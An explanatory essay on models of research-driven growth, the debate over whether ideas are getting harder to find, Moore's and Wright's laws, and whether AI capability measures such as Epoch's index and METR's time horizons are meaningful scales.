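The economist Charles Jones, who later devised the recipe model, proposed this explanation in 1995 as a correction to an influential model by Paul Romer. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, set out both models. In Romer's, the number of new ideas each year is proportional to both the number of researchers and the stock of existing ideas. A fixed number of researchers therefore sustains the same percentage growth for ever, and twice as many researchers double the growth rate. American research had expanded enormously without any such acceleration, so Jones let the effect of existing ideas vary:

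dA/dt = δLA^φ

Here A is the stock of ideas or, for a single technology, its performance. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for researchers' basic productivity. Romer's model is the case φ = 1. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

g = δLA^(φ−1)

When φ is below 1, this rate rises with L but falls as A grows, so it stays constant only if the two effects cancel out. If L grows at rate n, the right-hand side grows at rate n − (1 − φ)g. Setting this to zero gives

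g = n/(1 − φ)

Research labour that grows by 5% a year sustains performance growth of 10% a year if φ is 0.5, but only 2.5% if φ is −1. Any φ below 1 can therefore produce a straight line on a logarithmic axis, as long as research labour keeps growing at a constant rate. A one-off doubling of the research staff speeds up progress for a while but doesn't change the long-run growth rate.

Romer eventually accepted this view. In a 2018 interview quoted in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, 2021), he said that Jones was right about the need for some kind of diminishing returns.

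### When research labour stops growing

Suppose that φ is 0.5, performance stands at 100, and research labour has been growing by 5% a year, so performance grows by 10% a year. If the number of researchers then stays fixed, the equation becomes dA/dt = √A, whose solution is A = (10 + t/2)². The table compares this path with continued growth in research labour.

| Year | Performance, labour still growing | Gain per year | Growth rate | Performance, labour fixed | Gain per year | Growth rate |
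|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 10% | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| 10 | 272 | 27 | 10% | 225 | 15 | 6.7% |
| 20 | 739 | 74 | 10% | 400 | 20 | 5.0% |
| 40 | 5,460 | 546 | 10% | 900 | 30 | 3.3% |

With a fixed staff, the absolute gain triples in forty years while the percentage growth rate falls by two-thirds. Absolute gains rise over time whenever φ is above zero and shrink when it is below zero.

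The equation also separates the contribution of knowledge from that of extra researchers. When labour keeps growing, the yearly gain in year 20 is 7.4 times the original, because there are 2.7 times as many researchers and each adds 2.7 times as much in absolute terms by starting from a higher level. On any steady trend, accumulated knowledge accounts for a share φ of the growth in absolute gains, measured on a logarithmic scale, and more research accounts for the remaining 1 − φ. This split assumes that Jones's equation is correct and that δ doesn't change.

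### The research behind Moore's law

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compares the growth in research effort with progress in several industries and in the economy as a whole. It defines research productivity as the growth rate of output divided by the effective number of researchers, estimated by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers.

For computer chips, output was measured by the number of transistors on a chip, which grew by about 35% a year between 1971 and 2014. Over the same period, the effective number of researchers rose more than 18-fold, or 6.7% a year, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18. It also fell in farming and medicine. In research on heart disease and various cancers, it fell by factors between 1.2 and 25.3.

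For the economy as a whole, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research output by growth in total factor productivity (TFP), the part of economic growth that increases in labour and capital can't account for. On this measure, research productivity fell 41-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s. The paper estimates that the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep economic growth constant.

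Guzey and colleagues calculate that the yearly increase in transistors per chip was about 1.16 million times larger in 2014 than in 1971. An 18-fold increase in researchers explains only a small part of that, and the remaining factor of about 64,000 implies a φ of about 0.79. For the economy as a whole, research effort that doubles every 13 years grows by 5.3% a year, so if TFP grows by about 1.7% a year, φ is about −2. This suggests that earlier progress helped chip engineers a great deal, though not quite enough to sustain the trend without more researchers. In the wider economy, earlier progress seems to have made even the same absolute gain harder to achieve.

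In Jones's equation, the extra researchers matter a great deal even with a φ of 0.79, which is fairly close to 1. If the number of researchers had stayed at its 1971 level, the equation implies that transistor counts would have risen about 700-fold by 2014, instead of more than a millionfold, and that their growth rate would have fallen to about 8% a year.

### Disputes over units, effort and output

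The result for chips depends on what counts as one idea. Bloom and colleagues define ideas so that a constant flow of them produces constant percentage growth. Guzey and colleagues point out that if each idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, research productivity rose 64,000-fold while the chips followed the same straight line. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is a convention and write that a more accurate title for their paper would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

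The two figures are consistent because one divides the relative gain by the number of researchers and the other divides the absolute gain by the same number. Jones's equation produces both when φ is 0.79. A forecaster needs the relative figure to judge whether the straight line can continue. The absolute figure is needed to judge whether accumulated knowledge makes researchers more productive in absolute terms, which it clearly does for chips.

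Guzey and colleagues have a stronger objection to the medical results. Bloom and colleagues measured absolute gains in medicine, counting the years of life saved, because life expectancy doesn't grow exponentially. But they kept percentage gains for crops, although crop yields also grew in roughly a straight line on an ordinary axis. The choice matters because medical research productivity between 1975 and 2006 fell by a factor of 1.9 if each idea raises life expectancy by a fixed percentage, but rose by a factor of 1.2 if each idea adds less the longer people already live. Using different measures makes it hard to compare the fields, or to conclude from all of them together that ideas are getting harder to find.

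In their reply, printed with the critique, Bloom and colleagues argue that steady absolute gains strengthen their case. If even a constant yearly gain needs rapidly growing research, they reason, constant percentage growth must be harder still. This correctly answers the question in their alternative title, but it doesn't show that the difficulty of finding a single idea has changed.

#### Counting the researchers

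The 18-fold increase includes all research at the main semiconductor firms, some of which had nothing to do with chips. When Bloom and colleagues adjusted for this, the increase fell to eightfold. Guzey and colleagues suggest that correcting for the many other uses semiconductors now have, such as solar cells and sensors, might halve the figure again. They also suggest that the most talented engineers may have moved to software companies, so that each remaining researcher produces fewer ideas, and that large old firms may use their researchers less effectively.

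Dividing research spending by wages should account for a decline in researchers' talent, because less able researchers earn less. Guzey and colleagues reply that pay varies much less than ability. For example, Steve Wozniak, the engineer who designed Apple's first computers, earned $25,000 a year at Hewlett-Packard in 1976, when the average man with a four-year degree earned $20,516.

With all four corrections, effort on Moore's law would have halved instead of growing 18-fold. Guzey and colleagues present this as a hypothetical exercise and find it implausible that effort stayed constant. Their first two corrections concern how many researchers work on chips, while those for talent and bureaucracy concern how much researchers achieve. If only the first two apply, effort rose fourfold and φ is 0.90. Constant effort would then have raised transistor counts about 6,000-fold, about one two-hundredth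 of the actual rise. The exact growth of effort is uncertain, but under Jones's equation even a modest increase accounts for a large part of the final level.

#### Productivity and patents

The economy-wide result depends on whether TFP measures innovation, and Guzey and colleagues argue that it doesn't. American TFP fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982. In the same years the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000, crop yields rose by 16% and life expectancy by 2.6 years. Italy's TFP was lower in 2019 than in 1970. Recessions and misallocated capital can reduce TFP without a loss of knowledge, and free services such as Wikipedia barely add to TFP.

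TFP may grow by a roughly constant amount each year rather than exponentially. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, found this pattern, with occasional changes in the yearly amount, such as one around 1930. Callum Jones, Lopez-Salido and Philippon, in *Is Growth Additive?*, found the same pattern in American data with a different statistical method. If research has expanded while the yearly gain stayed constant, φ is below zero for TFP. The 41-fold fall is then better evidence about TFP, and everything else that affects it, than about the improvement of any particular technology.

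Fort and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring patents and economic growth separately. They linked American patents to nearly all private firms from 1977 onwards. Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research spending rose between 1977 and 2017, although they fell among the publicly traded firms that many earlier studies had used. When a firm raised its research spending by 10%, its patents rose by about 2.6% at the start of the period and 4.8% at the end. The link between growth in a firm's patents and growth in its sales per worker did not weaken. They conclude that other factors, such as weaker spillovers of ideas between firms, may have slowed economic growth.

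Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, also found that the returns to research in American manufacturing rose sharply between 1976 and 2018. They think growing technological rivalry now makes firms' inventions obsolete faster. Each firm can then gain more from its research while the economy as a whole gains no more than before.

These results are evidence against a strongly negative φ, but they don't show that φ is 1. In Jones's equation, the number of new ideas per researcher is δA^φ, which rises over time for any φ above zero. More patents per dollar are therefore compatible with a φ of 0.5 or 0.8, and with a straight line that needs ever more research. Fort and colleagues also acknowledge that patents represent only some ideas.

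### Chips, turbines and drugs

In his 2008 talk, Magee argued that research effort alone does not explain how fast a field improves. He compared three fields between 1965 and 2004 to show that fields with similar growth in research spending had improved at different rates.

| Field | Research spending, 1965 | Research spending, 2004 | Increase | Share of revenue spent on research | Improvement per year |
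|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | $125 million | $28 billion | 224-fold | 11%, later 15% | 35% |
| Turbines | $150 million | $9 billion | 60-fold | 19%, later 9% | 4% |
| Drugs | $150 million | $51 billion | 340-fold | 15%, later 19% | Under 1% |

Magee's slide gives a total improvement of ten-million-fold for chips and about tenfold for turbines. His yearly rates imply smaller gains, between 100,000-fold and a million-fold for chips and about fivefold for turbines, but chips improved far more either way. The spending figures also appear not to be adjusted for inflation. American consumer prices rose about sixfold over the period, so the real increases would be closer to 37-fold, 10-fold and 57-fold.

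The comparison is good evidence that money alone doesn't determine how fast a technology improves. Drug companies increased their spending the most and, on Magee's measure, got the least improvement for it. He suggested that competition for market share pushes firms to spend beyond the point where more money helps. He also suggested that results from one round of experiments take time to reach the next, however many people take part. He looked to the technologies themselves to explain why some improve faster than others, as he did in his later model with Basnet.

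But the table can't show whether chips would have followed their trend without the extra research, because it includes no chip industry that kept its spending at the 1965 level. Jones's equation can fit all three fields if φ differs between them. With the inflation-adjusted figures, φ would be about 0.7 for chips, −0.5 for turbines and below −9 for drugs. But Fort and colleagues object that such a model can always be made to match the data by adjusting its exponent, and a φ below −9 describes the disappointing record of drug research without explaining it. The metric may also account for part of that record, since no single number measures how well drugs in general work.

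Magee also questioned the direction of causation. As a technology improves, firms sell more of it, and they tend to spend a fairly stable share of their revenue on research. The chip industry's spending grew 224-fold mainly because its revenue grew more than 160-fold, judging by the shares in the table. Research spending would then rise as a result of progress. This doesn't mean that the spending was useless, because an effect of past progress can still be a cause of future progress. If research labour grows in proportion to A^ψ, where ψ (psi) is another constant, Jones's equation becomes

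dA/dt = bA^(φ+ψ)

with b as a constant. When φ and ψ add up to 1, the result is the same exponential as in Magee's feedback argument. Knowledge provides part of the feedback and the growing budget provides the rest. The trend would then depend on sales, and would slow when customers stopped buying more.

Performance grew exponentially even in domains where the number of patents did not, which is another argument for Magee's view. Singh and colleagues treat patents as a measure of effort and conclude that Moore's law is independent of effort over the long term. But a few decades of noisy data can't distinguish a φ slightly below 1 from a φ of exactly 1, so some of these domains may have been slowing down unnoticed.

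### Sahal's result

Wright's law raises the same problem with a different input. Its equivalence to Moore's law under exponentially growing production is a 1979 result by Devendra Sahal. In symbols, Wright's law relates unit cost c to cumulative production Q:

c = aQ^(−b)

where a and b are constants. If cumulative production grows exponentially, Q is Q₀·exp(rt), and substituting this gives

c = aQ₀^(−b)·exp(−brt)

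Cost then falls exponentially over time at the rate br. If each doubling of production cuts cost by 20%, b is 0.322. If cumulative production also grows by 30% a year, r is 0.262 and cost falls by about 8% a year. This forecast is the same whether production or time drives the fall, but the difference matters for policy. A subsidy that doubled r would make cost fall by 15.5% a year if production is the driver, but cost would still fall by 8% if time is.

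Only changes in production growth can separate the two laws. Lafond and colleagues show that Wright's law forecasts are more accurate when production growth has varied a lot, because the variation makes it possible to estimate how strongly cost responds to production. Most of their data contain little such variation.

Even when production varies, falling costs can be the cause. People buy more of a product when it gets cheaper, so production would rise as costs fell even if manufacturers learned nothing from experience. Wartime data can help with this problem, because armies order tanks and aircraft for military reasons and not because the price has fallen. Singh and colleagues report that a later study by Lafond and others examined military products in the Second World War and found that growing experience and the passage of time contributed about equally to the fall in costs. Wartime factories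 had unusual workers and management, so the even split may not apply elsewhere, but it suggests that neither law is the whole explanation.

### Predictions for a slowdown in inputs

A period in which inputs stop growing would be a much better test than another decade of smooth growth. If research labour has been growing at rate n on a steady trend and then stays constant, Jones's equation predicts a growth rate of

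g/(1 + nt)

after t years. The rate has therefore halved after 1/n years, whatever the value of φ. For chips, where n was 6.7% a year, this takes about 15 years. The same formula describes Wright's law when annual production stops growing, with r in place of n, so in the example above the fall in cost would slow to half its rate in less than four years.

| Explanation | Percentage growth after the input stops growing | Yearly gain in the metric's own units |
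|---|---|---|
| Knowledge feedback with effort unimportant (Magee) | Stays the same | Keeps growing at the same rate |
| Romer's model, φ = 1 | Stays the same | Keeps growing at the same rate |
| Jones's model, φ between 0 and 1 | Halves after 1/n years and keeps falling | Grows more and more slowly |
| Jones's model, φ below 0 | Halves after 1/n years and keeps falling | Shrinks |
| Wright's law, b below 1 | Halves after 1/r years and keeps falling | Shrinks, for output per dollar |

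Magee's and Romer's predictions differ only while effort is growing, when Romer expects the growth rate to rise. If research labour starts growing half as fast, Jones's model predicts that progress will gradually slow to half its former rate. In a field where effort has grown slowly, the first few years after it stops growing will hardly distinguish the explanations, so an observer who sees the trend continue for five years might wrongly conclude that effort doesn't matter.

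### AI's growing inputs

AI developers have increased their inputs much faster than chipmakers did. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train leading models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and that the cost of the largest training runs had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Algorithms also improved. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language modelling halved about every eight months, equivalent to a 2.8-fold gain in efficiency each year. The plausible range for the halving time is 5 to 14 months.

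If developers' computing power grows 4.5-fold a year and better algorithms make each calculation 2.8 times as useful each year, effective computing power grows about 13-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, roughly 60% of that growth comes from more computing power and 40% from better algorithms.

Adding researchers, the input in Jones's equation, improves a technology gradually, whereas adding computing power directly makes the next model more capable. A freeze in computing power would therefore slow progress almost immediately. Suppose that time horizons double every four months and that a given percentage increase in effective computing power always lengthens them by the same percentage. If computing power stopped growing while algorithms kept improving at the same rate, the doubling time would rise to about ten months, or 8 to 14 months across the plausible range for algorithmic progress.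 If only spending stopped growing, and computing power per dollar kept rising as the estimates imply, the doubling time would be about six months. These figures are only a rough guide because they combine input estimates from before 2025 with a more recent pace of progress.

Algorithms might not keep improving at the same rate, either. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which also need computing power, and the number of people doing this work has grown quickly. If the combined research effort had been doubling every year and then stopped growing, Jones's equation implies that the rate of algorithmic progress would halve in about 17 months. Because effort had been growing so fast, the slowdown would show its role in progress much sooner than a similar freeze would have in chips.

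AI could replace some of the missing growth in effort, as METR's findings about Anthropic suggest. In Jones's equation, AI's help with research is extra research labour that increases as the models improve, so it raises ψ. If φ + ψ reaches 1, algorithmic progress could continue at a constant percentage rate without any more human researchers, and above 1 it would accelerate. But AI's help may not be able to keep growing while computing power stays fixed, because AI systems also need computing power to do research.

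## Whether AI capability has a scale on which absolute gains mean anything

Estimating how much research or computing power adds to progress requires a metric whose units stay the same size. Calculations per second is such a metric, but AI capability may not have one. Without such a metric, nobody can tell whether the latest gain in AI capability was larger than the gain before it, let alone whether accumulated knowledge made it larger.

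### Order, intervals and ratios

An ordinal scale only ranks things. Someone who sorts five cups of water by touch knows that the fourth is hotter than the second, but not by how much. An interval scale adds a unit that is the same size all along the scale. In Celsius, the rise from 20 to 30 degrees is half as large as the rise from 100 to 120. It is still half as large in Fahrenheit, where the two rises are 18 and 36 degrees.

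Celsius and Fahrenheit both have an arbitrary zero, so ratios of temperatures on these scales mean nothing. Warming from 10 °C to 20 °C doubles the number in Celsius, but in Fahrenheit the number rises only from 50 to 68. A ratio scale has a true zero. In kelvins, which start at absolute zero, the same temperatures are about 283 and 293, so the warmer one is 3.5% higher.

Calling a gain "tenfold" requires a ratio scale. Calling it "larger in absolute terms" requires at least an interval scale, because the phrase compares two differences. On an ordinal scale, an analyst can replace the scores with any other numbers in the same order. If three machines score 1, 10 and 100, the second gain is ten times the first. If the analyst changes the scores to 0, 1 and 2, the gains are equal, and with 0, 90 and 99 the second gain is a tenth of the first.

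Absolute gains in calculations per second are meaningful because zero means no calculations, and two computers that each do 1,000 a second do 2,000 between them. AI ability doesn't add up in this way, because two models that can each complete one-hour tasks don't make one model that can complete two-hour tasks.

### Why benchmark scores flatten

The simplest measure of an AI model is the percentage of a benchmark's questions that it answers correctly. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a formula for the expected score:

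score = 1/(1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's steepness, which determines how sharply the benchmark separates models. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

Epoch AI estimates the same difficulty, 145.4, for WeirdML and for ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles. The steepness is 0.21 for ARC-AGI and 0.08 for WeirdML. The table applies the formula to an imaginary series of models, each ten points more able than the last.

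| Ability | ARC-AGI score | WeirdML score |
|---|---|---|
| 115 | 0.2% | 8% |
| 125 | 1.4% | 16% |
| 135 | 10% | 30% |
| 145 | 48% | 49% |
| 155 | 88% | 68% |
| 165 | 98.4% | 83% |
| 175 | 99.8% | 91% |

Ability rises steadily, but the ARC-AGI score barely moves at first, then rises by about 40 points in each of two steps, then almost stops. A forecaster who saw only this benchmark would report a take-off followed by a plateau. The logistic formula is an assumption, but any score that cannot pass 100% has to flatten as models approach that limit. If the models' ability were accelerating, the score would flatten sooner. This S-curve comes from the test's maximum score rather than from a limit of the technology, which is the cause in Foster's account.

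Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the leading models score so close to the maximum that the benchmark no longer separates them. Faulty questions can lower the maximum below 100%, and random guessing raises the minimum to about 25% when each question has four possible answers.

Scores in the middle of the range are also hard to interpret. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* uses FrontierMath, a benchmark of 300 difficult mathematics problems, as an example. A 20-point jump means a model solved 60 more problems. The model may have become much better at mathematics, or it may have learned one skill that 60 similar problems required. One model can also solve more of the easier problems than another but fewer of the hardest, so it is unclear which is better.

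### How Epoch AI computes its index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind the ECI to compare models across saturated benchmarks. They used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairs, and estimated the ability of each model and the difficulty and steepness of each benchmark that together best reproduced the scores. Two models that were never scored on the same benchmark can still be compared through other models that were scored on the benchmarks used for each.

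The calculation doesn't use release dates, so the steady rise of the frontier (the best ability available at each date) is a finding rather than an assumption. Ho and colleagues estimated that the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year on their original scale, on which GPT-5 was at 2.65.

The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are in Celsius. Predicted scores stay the same if 50 is added to every ability and difficulty, which preserves the differences between them, or if all of them are doubled and every steepness is halved. The index's fixed points of 130 and 150 are also arbitrary, so it makes no sense to call GPT-5 "15% more capable" than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

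The index could still be an interval scale. Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes it as linear and states that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. The size of these intervals depends on the logistic formula. With a steepness of 1, scores of 50%, 73%, 88% and 95% lie one unit of ability apart. If ability were proportional to the score, the same three steps would be 23, 15 and 7 points. Lewis notes in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that Ho and colleagues tried a straight line, cut off at 0% and 100%, and that it fitted the data about as well as the logistic curve, with an r² of about 0.87 in both cases.

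Lewis concedes that changing the formula would alter small differences between models more than the overall trend. His more serious objection is that the method assumes every benchmark's curve has the same shape and differs only in position and steepness. If the shapes can differ freely, the data determine only the order of the models.

A smooth chart is weak evidence that gains on the index are meaningful, because the index has a correlation of about 0.97 with the models' rank order. Rank is a poor measure of progress, since a company could add 100 places by releasing 100 tiny upgrades.

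People's impressions don't clearly support the intervals either. Ho and colleagues estimated that models may have gained about twice as much ability between GPT-4 and GPT-5 as between GPT-3 and GPT-4, but many users found the earlier jump more impressive. They suggested that this mismatch might arise because the many models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made that progress less noticeable, and because the data on older models were sparse.

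Chess ratings have a better-defined unit. A 100-point Elo lead gives a player an expected score of about 64% at any level of play. Researchers could rate AI models the same way by treating each test question as a game. The unit would then have a fixed meaning, but only in terms of the odds of answering questions correctly.

Those odds also depend on how precise the test is. Suppose Alice is 10% more productive than Bob. An interviewer who can detect a 1% difference will nearly always choose Alice, while one who can detect only differences of 50% or more will choose her little more than half the time. Alice would have a much higher rating with the first interviewer, although her productivity is the same.

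### How METR computes a time horizon

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people instead of by how models score on it. For its original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, it assembled 170 tasks. The shortest, such as picking out a particular type of file from four names, take a person a few seconds. One of the longer ones, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes about eight hours.

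METR collected more than 800 timed attempts by professionals and estimated the times for 21 tasks that had no such attempts. For each of the other tasks, it used the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. If two people take one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half.

Each model then attempted every task about eight times. METR counted each attempt as a success or a failure and fitted a curve for the probability of success:

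p = 1/(1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β is the steepness. If h is one hour and β is 0.86, the model succeeds on 80% of 12-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks, 20% of five-hour tasks and 6% of 25-hour tasks.

This is the formula behind the ECI, with the logarithm of the horizon in place of ability and the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. Because the times come from people, the horizon is measured in minutes, a unit that doesn't depend on AI scores.

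The unit depends on which people METR times. On a set of repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A task that takes a contractor an hour could therefore take a maintainer 3 to 12 minutes. As with other errors in the human times, this affects the relative sizes of the gains only if the ratio varies with task length.

The fitted curve is another source of error. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), reasonable alternatives to the logistic curve lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Lewis points out that better results on short tasks can lower a model's 50% horizon. Changing all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to passes lowers its 50% horizon by about 25%, because the fitted curve becomes steeper and crosses 50%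 earlier.

### The same progress in two units

Ho and colleagues compared their ability estimates with METR's horizons and found that

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

with an r² of 0.85. The table applies this formula to four of their estimates.

| Model | Ability | Gain | Horizon from the formula | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | – | 3.8 minutes | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 1.97 | 0.37 | 15 minutes | 11 minutes |
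| o1 | 2.28 | 0.31 | 46 minutes | 31 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 0.37 | 181 minutes | 135 minutes |

The three gains in ability are nearly equal, while the gains in minutes grow about twelvefold. The step from o1 to GPT-5 accounts for 35% of the total gain in ability and 76% of the total gain in minutes. Whether AI progress looks linear or exponential therefore depends on the unit, even for the same models. For its comparison of trends, Epoch AI took the logarithm of METR's horizons to put them on a roughly linear scale.

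The choice of unit also affects how the returns to computing power appear. From three families of Meta's LLaMA models, Ho and colleagues estimated that training with ten times as much computing power adds about 0.39 units of ability. By their formula, this multiplies the horizon by about 4.2. Each tenfold increase in computing power therefore adds the same amount of ability, but more minutes to the horizon than the last. The estimate is uncertain because the three families gave quite different results.

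If the trend continues, models would go from GPT-5's level to a horizon of 167 hours, or a working month, in about two years. The forecast is the same whether it uses 0.55 units a year or the equivalent 7.6-fold yearly growth in the horizon. Either scale therefore works for predicting when models will reach a given level, but comparing the sizes of gains requires an interval scale.

### A version update larger than all earlier progress

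Lewis bases his main argument on two of Anthropic's models. METR estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and that of Claude Opus 4.6 at 719 minutes. The gain of 426 minutes is larger than Opus 4.5's entire horizon. If ability were proportional to the horizon, this one update would have been a greater advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Lewis finds this implausible and concludes that the horizon cannot be a linear measure of ability.

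Any quantity that more than doubles gains more than it had before, so the result isn't specific to these models. With a doubling time of four months, the latest five months always add more than all earlier progress, whether the date is 2020 or 2026. Measuring from GPT-2 instead of zero makes almost no difference, since GPT-2's horizon was about two seconds.

The data comparing Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 are weak. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) gives a range of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes for Opus 4.5, which includes the later estimate for Opus 4.6. At an 80% success rate, the gain was only about 40% as large as all earlier progress. Lewis could instead use Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, because the horizon also more than doubled between them, at both success rates and with narrower ranges.

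The same thing happens with computer chips, where it isn't absurd. When the number of transistors on a chip rises 2.45-fold, the new chip has gained more transistors than the old one had in total, as anyone can check by counting. The claim about minutes is true in the same way. If METR's central estimates are right, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time had risen by more than its previous value after the update.

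The claim about ability is different, because people use the word for something broader than task length and have a rough sense of how large some gaps in ability are. Lewis compares this with democracy, where most people would agree that the gap between the United States and North Korea is larger than that between Iceland and the United States, although nobody has a unit for measuring either. By the same kind of judgement, a version update was not a larger advance than the invention of computers and language models together. This is a good reason not to call a model with twice the horizon twice as capable.

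Measured in minutes of time horizon, the update from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was 145% as large as all earlier progress. The figure would be 57% if ability were proportional to the square root of the horizon, and 10% if it were proportional to the logarithm, counting from GPT-2. Intuition may rule out the first figure, but it hardly helps us choose between the other two. Lewis also considers the possibility that the intuition is wrong, since people perceive brightness and loudness on roughly logarithmic scales.

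Temperature once had a similar problem. Mercury and alcohol expand differently, so thermometers that agree at the freezing and boiling points of water can disagree in between. Physicists settled on a common scale by improving their theories and instruments together over a long period. Lewis thinks AI might eventually get a scale this way, but he notes that it has few fixed points to check one against.

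A reader of his essay added that even the kelvin doesn't measure difficulty or importance. Cooling something by one degree is far harder near absolute zero than at room temperature. So even a good scale for ability would not guarantee that equal gains were equally hard to achieve or equally useful.

### Human time and difficulty

Lewis offers an explanation of why steady progress might appear as exponential growth in the horizon. He suggests that the time a person needs rises exponentially with the gap between the task's difficulty and the person's ability:

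time = 10^(difficulty − ability)

A person with an ability of 1 would take 10 minutes on a task of difficulty 2, 100 minutes on one of difficulty 3, and 1,000 minutes on one of difficulty 4. Someone with an ability of 1.3 would take half as long on each. If a model advanced by one level of difficulty at regular intervals, its horizon would grow tenfold each time, although its ability would rise in equal steps.

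Psychologists have found patterns that fit this formula. The times people take on a task are spread roughly symmetrically on a logarithmic scale, and a more able person tends to be faster by a constant factor. But this evidence supports only the formula's claim about ability. To test whether time rises exponentially with difficulty, researchers would need a separate measure of difficulty with equal units. Otherwise the formula just defines difficulty as the logarithm of time. Fithian also found that among tasks of about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI systems, so the relationship cannot hold everywhere for machines.

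A METR staff member, responding online to a similar criticism, agreed that the relationship is natural and explained that a task at one level often consists of several tasks from the level below. Buying groceries, for example, involves driving to the shop, shopping and driving home. If every task consists of three simpler ones of equal length and a level-one task takes 10 minutes, tasks at the next three levels take 30, 90 and 270 minutes.

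Lewis and METR therefore largely agree on the shape of the relationship. They differ over whether the level or the number of minutes better measures progress, which Lewis calls partly a matter of taste. Using minutes also has strange consequences for people. A child who goes from multiplication tables to a mathematics doctorate would have improved by many orders of magnitude. A model could also be 100 times better than an average expert and still be far below the best one.

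### What METR's test construction built in

If task lengths are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, a steady rise in the share of tasks completed means exponential growth in the time horizon. Lewis finds that a gain of about six percentage points on METR's tasks corresponds to one doubling. This is because the tasks range from one second to 30 hours, or 16.7 doublings, so each doubling covers about 6% of an evenly spread set. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that horizons calculated from overall success rates alone were usually within 25% of those from its full method.

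The METR staff member replied that the designers deliberately chose a wide range of task lengths but did not need an exactly logarithmic spread. Most of the empirical work went into showing that success rates follow a logistic curve when plotted against human time, which might not have been the case. *Time horizon limitations* mentions SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, on which a job's price did not correlate with a model's success. If price is a fair guide to the hours a job takes, a time horizon would mean little on that benchmark.

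The spacing of the tasks also affects the percentage score more than it affects the horizon. Suppose METR had spread its tasks evenly in minutes between zero and 30 hours. Moving from one-hour to two-hour tasks would have raised a model's score by about 3 percentage points, and moving from 10-hour to 20-hour tasks would have raised it by 33. In both cases METR would still have found that the horizon doubled, apart from measurement error.

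Nothing in the test forced successive models to double their horizons at regular intervals. Horizons could have grown by ten minutes a year, in which case METR's chart would have flattened on a logarithmic axis. The exponential trend is therefore a finding about task length over time. The test's design doesn't show that task length is proportional to ability, and METR doesn't claim that it does.

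### Task length as something people pay for

Defenders of the horizon can argue that later gains are larger in a way that matters without calling it a measure of ability. Employers pay for labour by the hour, so a model that can do a two-hour task replaces twice as much paid work as one that can do a one-hour task. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* also treats the horizon as one of the few AI measures with natural units.

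This works for a single task, but not for a year's work. A customer whose model can do one-hour tasks can already replace eight hours of labour by giving it eight of them, without an eight-hour horizon. A longer horizon adds value only for work that is hard to divide into shorter, separate pieces. The value of another doubling depends on how much of that work there is at each length, which a horizon doesn't measure.

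METR warns that doubling a model's time horizon does not double the degree of automation. Suppose an engineer supervises a model on a 100-hour project. If the model needs help every hour and each intervention takes 15 minutes, the engineer spends 25 hours helping. With twice the horizon, the engineer steps in half as often but has more code to understand each time, and the errors are more complicated. If each intervention now takes 25 minutes, the total is still nearly 21 hours. That is about a 1.2-fold improvement, the same as a METR staff member's guess for the effect of a doubling on long tasks.

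Results from real work are even less clear. According to Lewis, while horizons rose from about one hour to five, METR's studies of software engineers found productivity effects ranging from a 20% loss to a 20% gain, with many caveats. The horizon also depends on the kind of work. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks where a model must use a computer by looking at the screen than for software tasks.

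### Economic value as the scale

Lewis considers economic measures the least bad alternative. Money has a true zero and a unit, and amounts of it can be added. It also measures something people care about directly. A policymaker can understand what it would mean for unemployment to double, but has no obvious reason to care whether the ECI reaches 300. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* likewise describes economic data as slower to arrive and harder to collect, but generally more meaningful.

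The price of a model depends on much more than what it can do. If a competitor releases an equally good model for free, the first company's revenue may collapse even though its model hasn't changed. If all customers choose the best model, a very small advantage can bring in most of the market's revenue. Lewis gives the example of football, where the greatest players run only slightly faster than ordinary professionals but can earn many times as much. An economic scale might therefore exaggerate small differences in ability or hide large ones.

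Firms also need time to reorganize their work around a new model, so this year's revenue may reflect abilities that models have had for some time. Investors can subsidize prices, and AI companies and their suppliers can buy from each other, which raises revenue without a matching benefit to final users. Comparisons over time are hard to adjust for inflation because the product changes so quickly.

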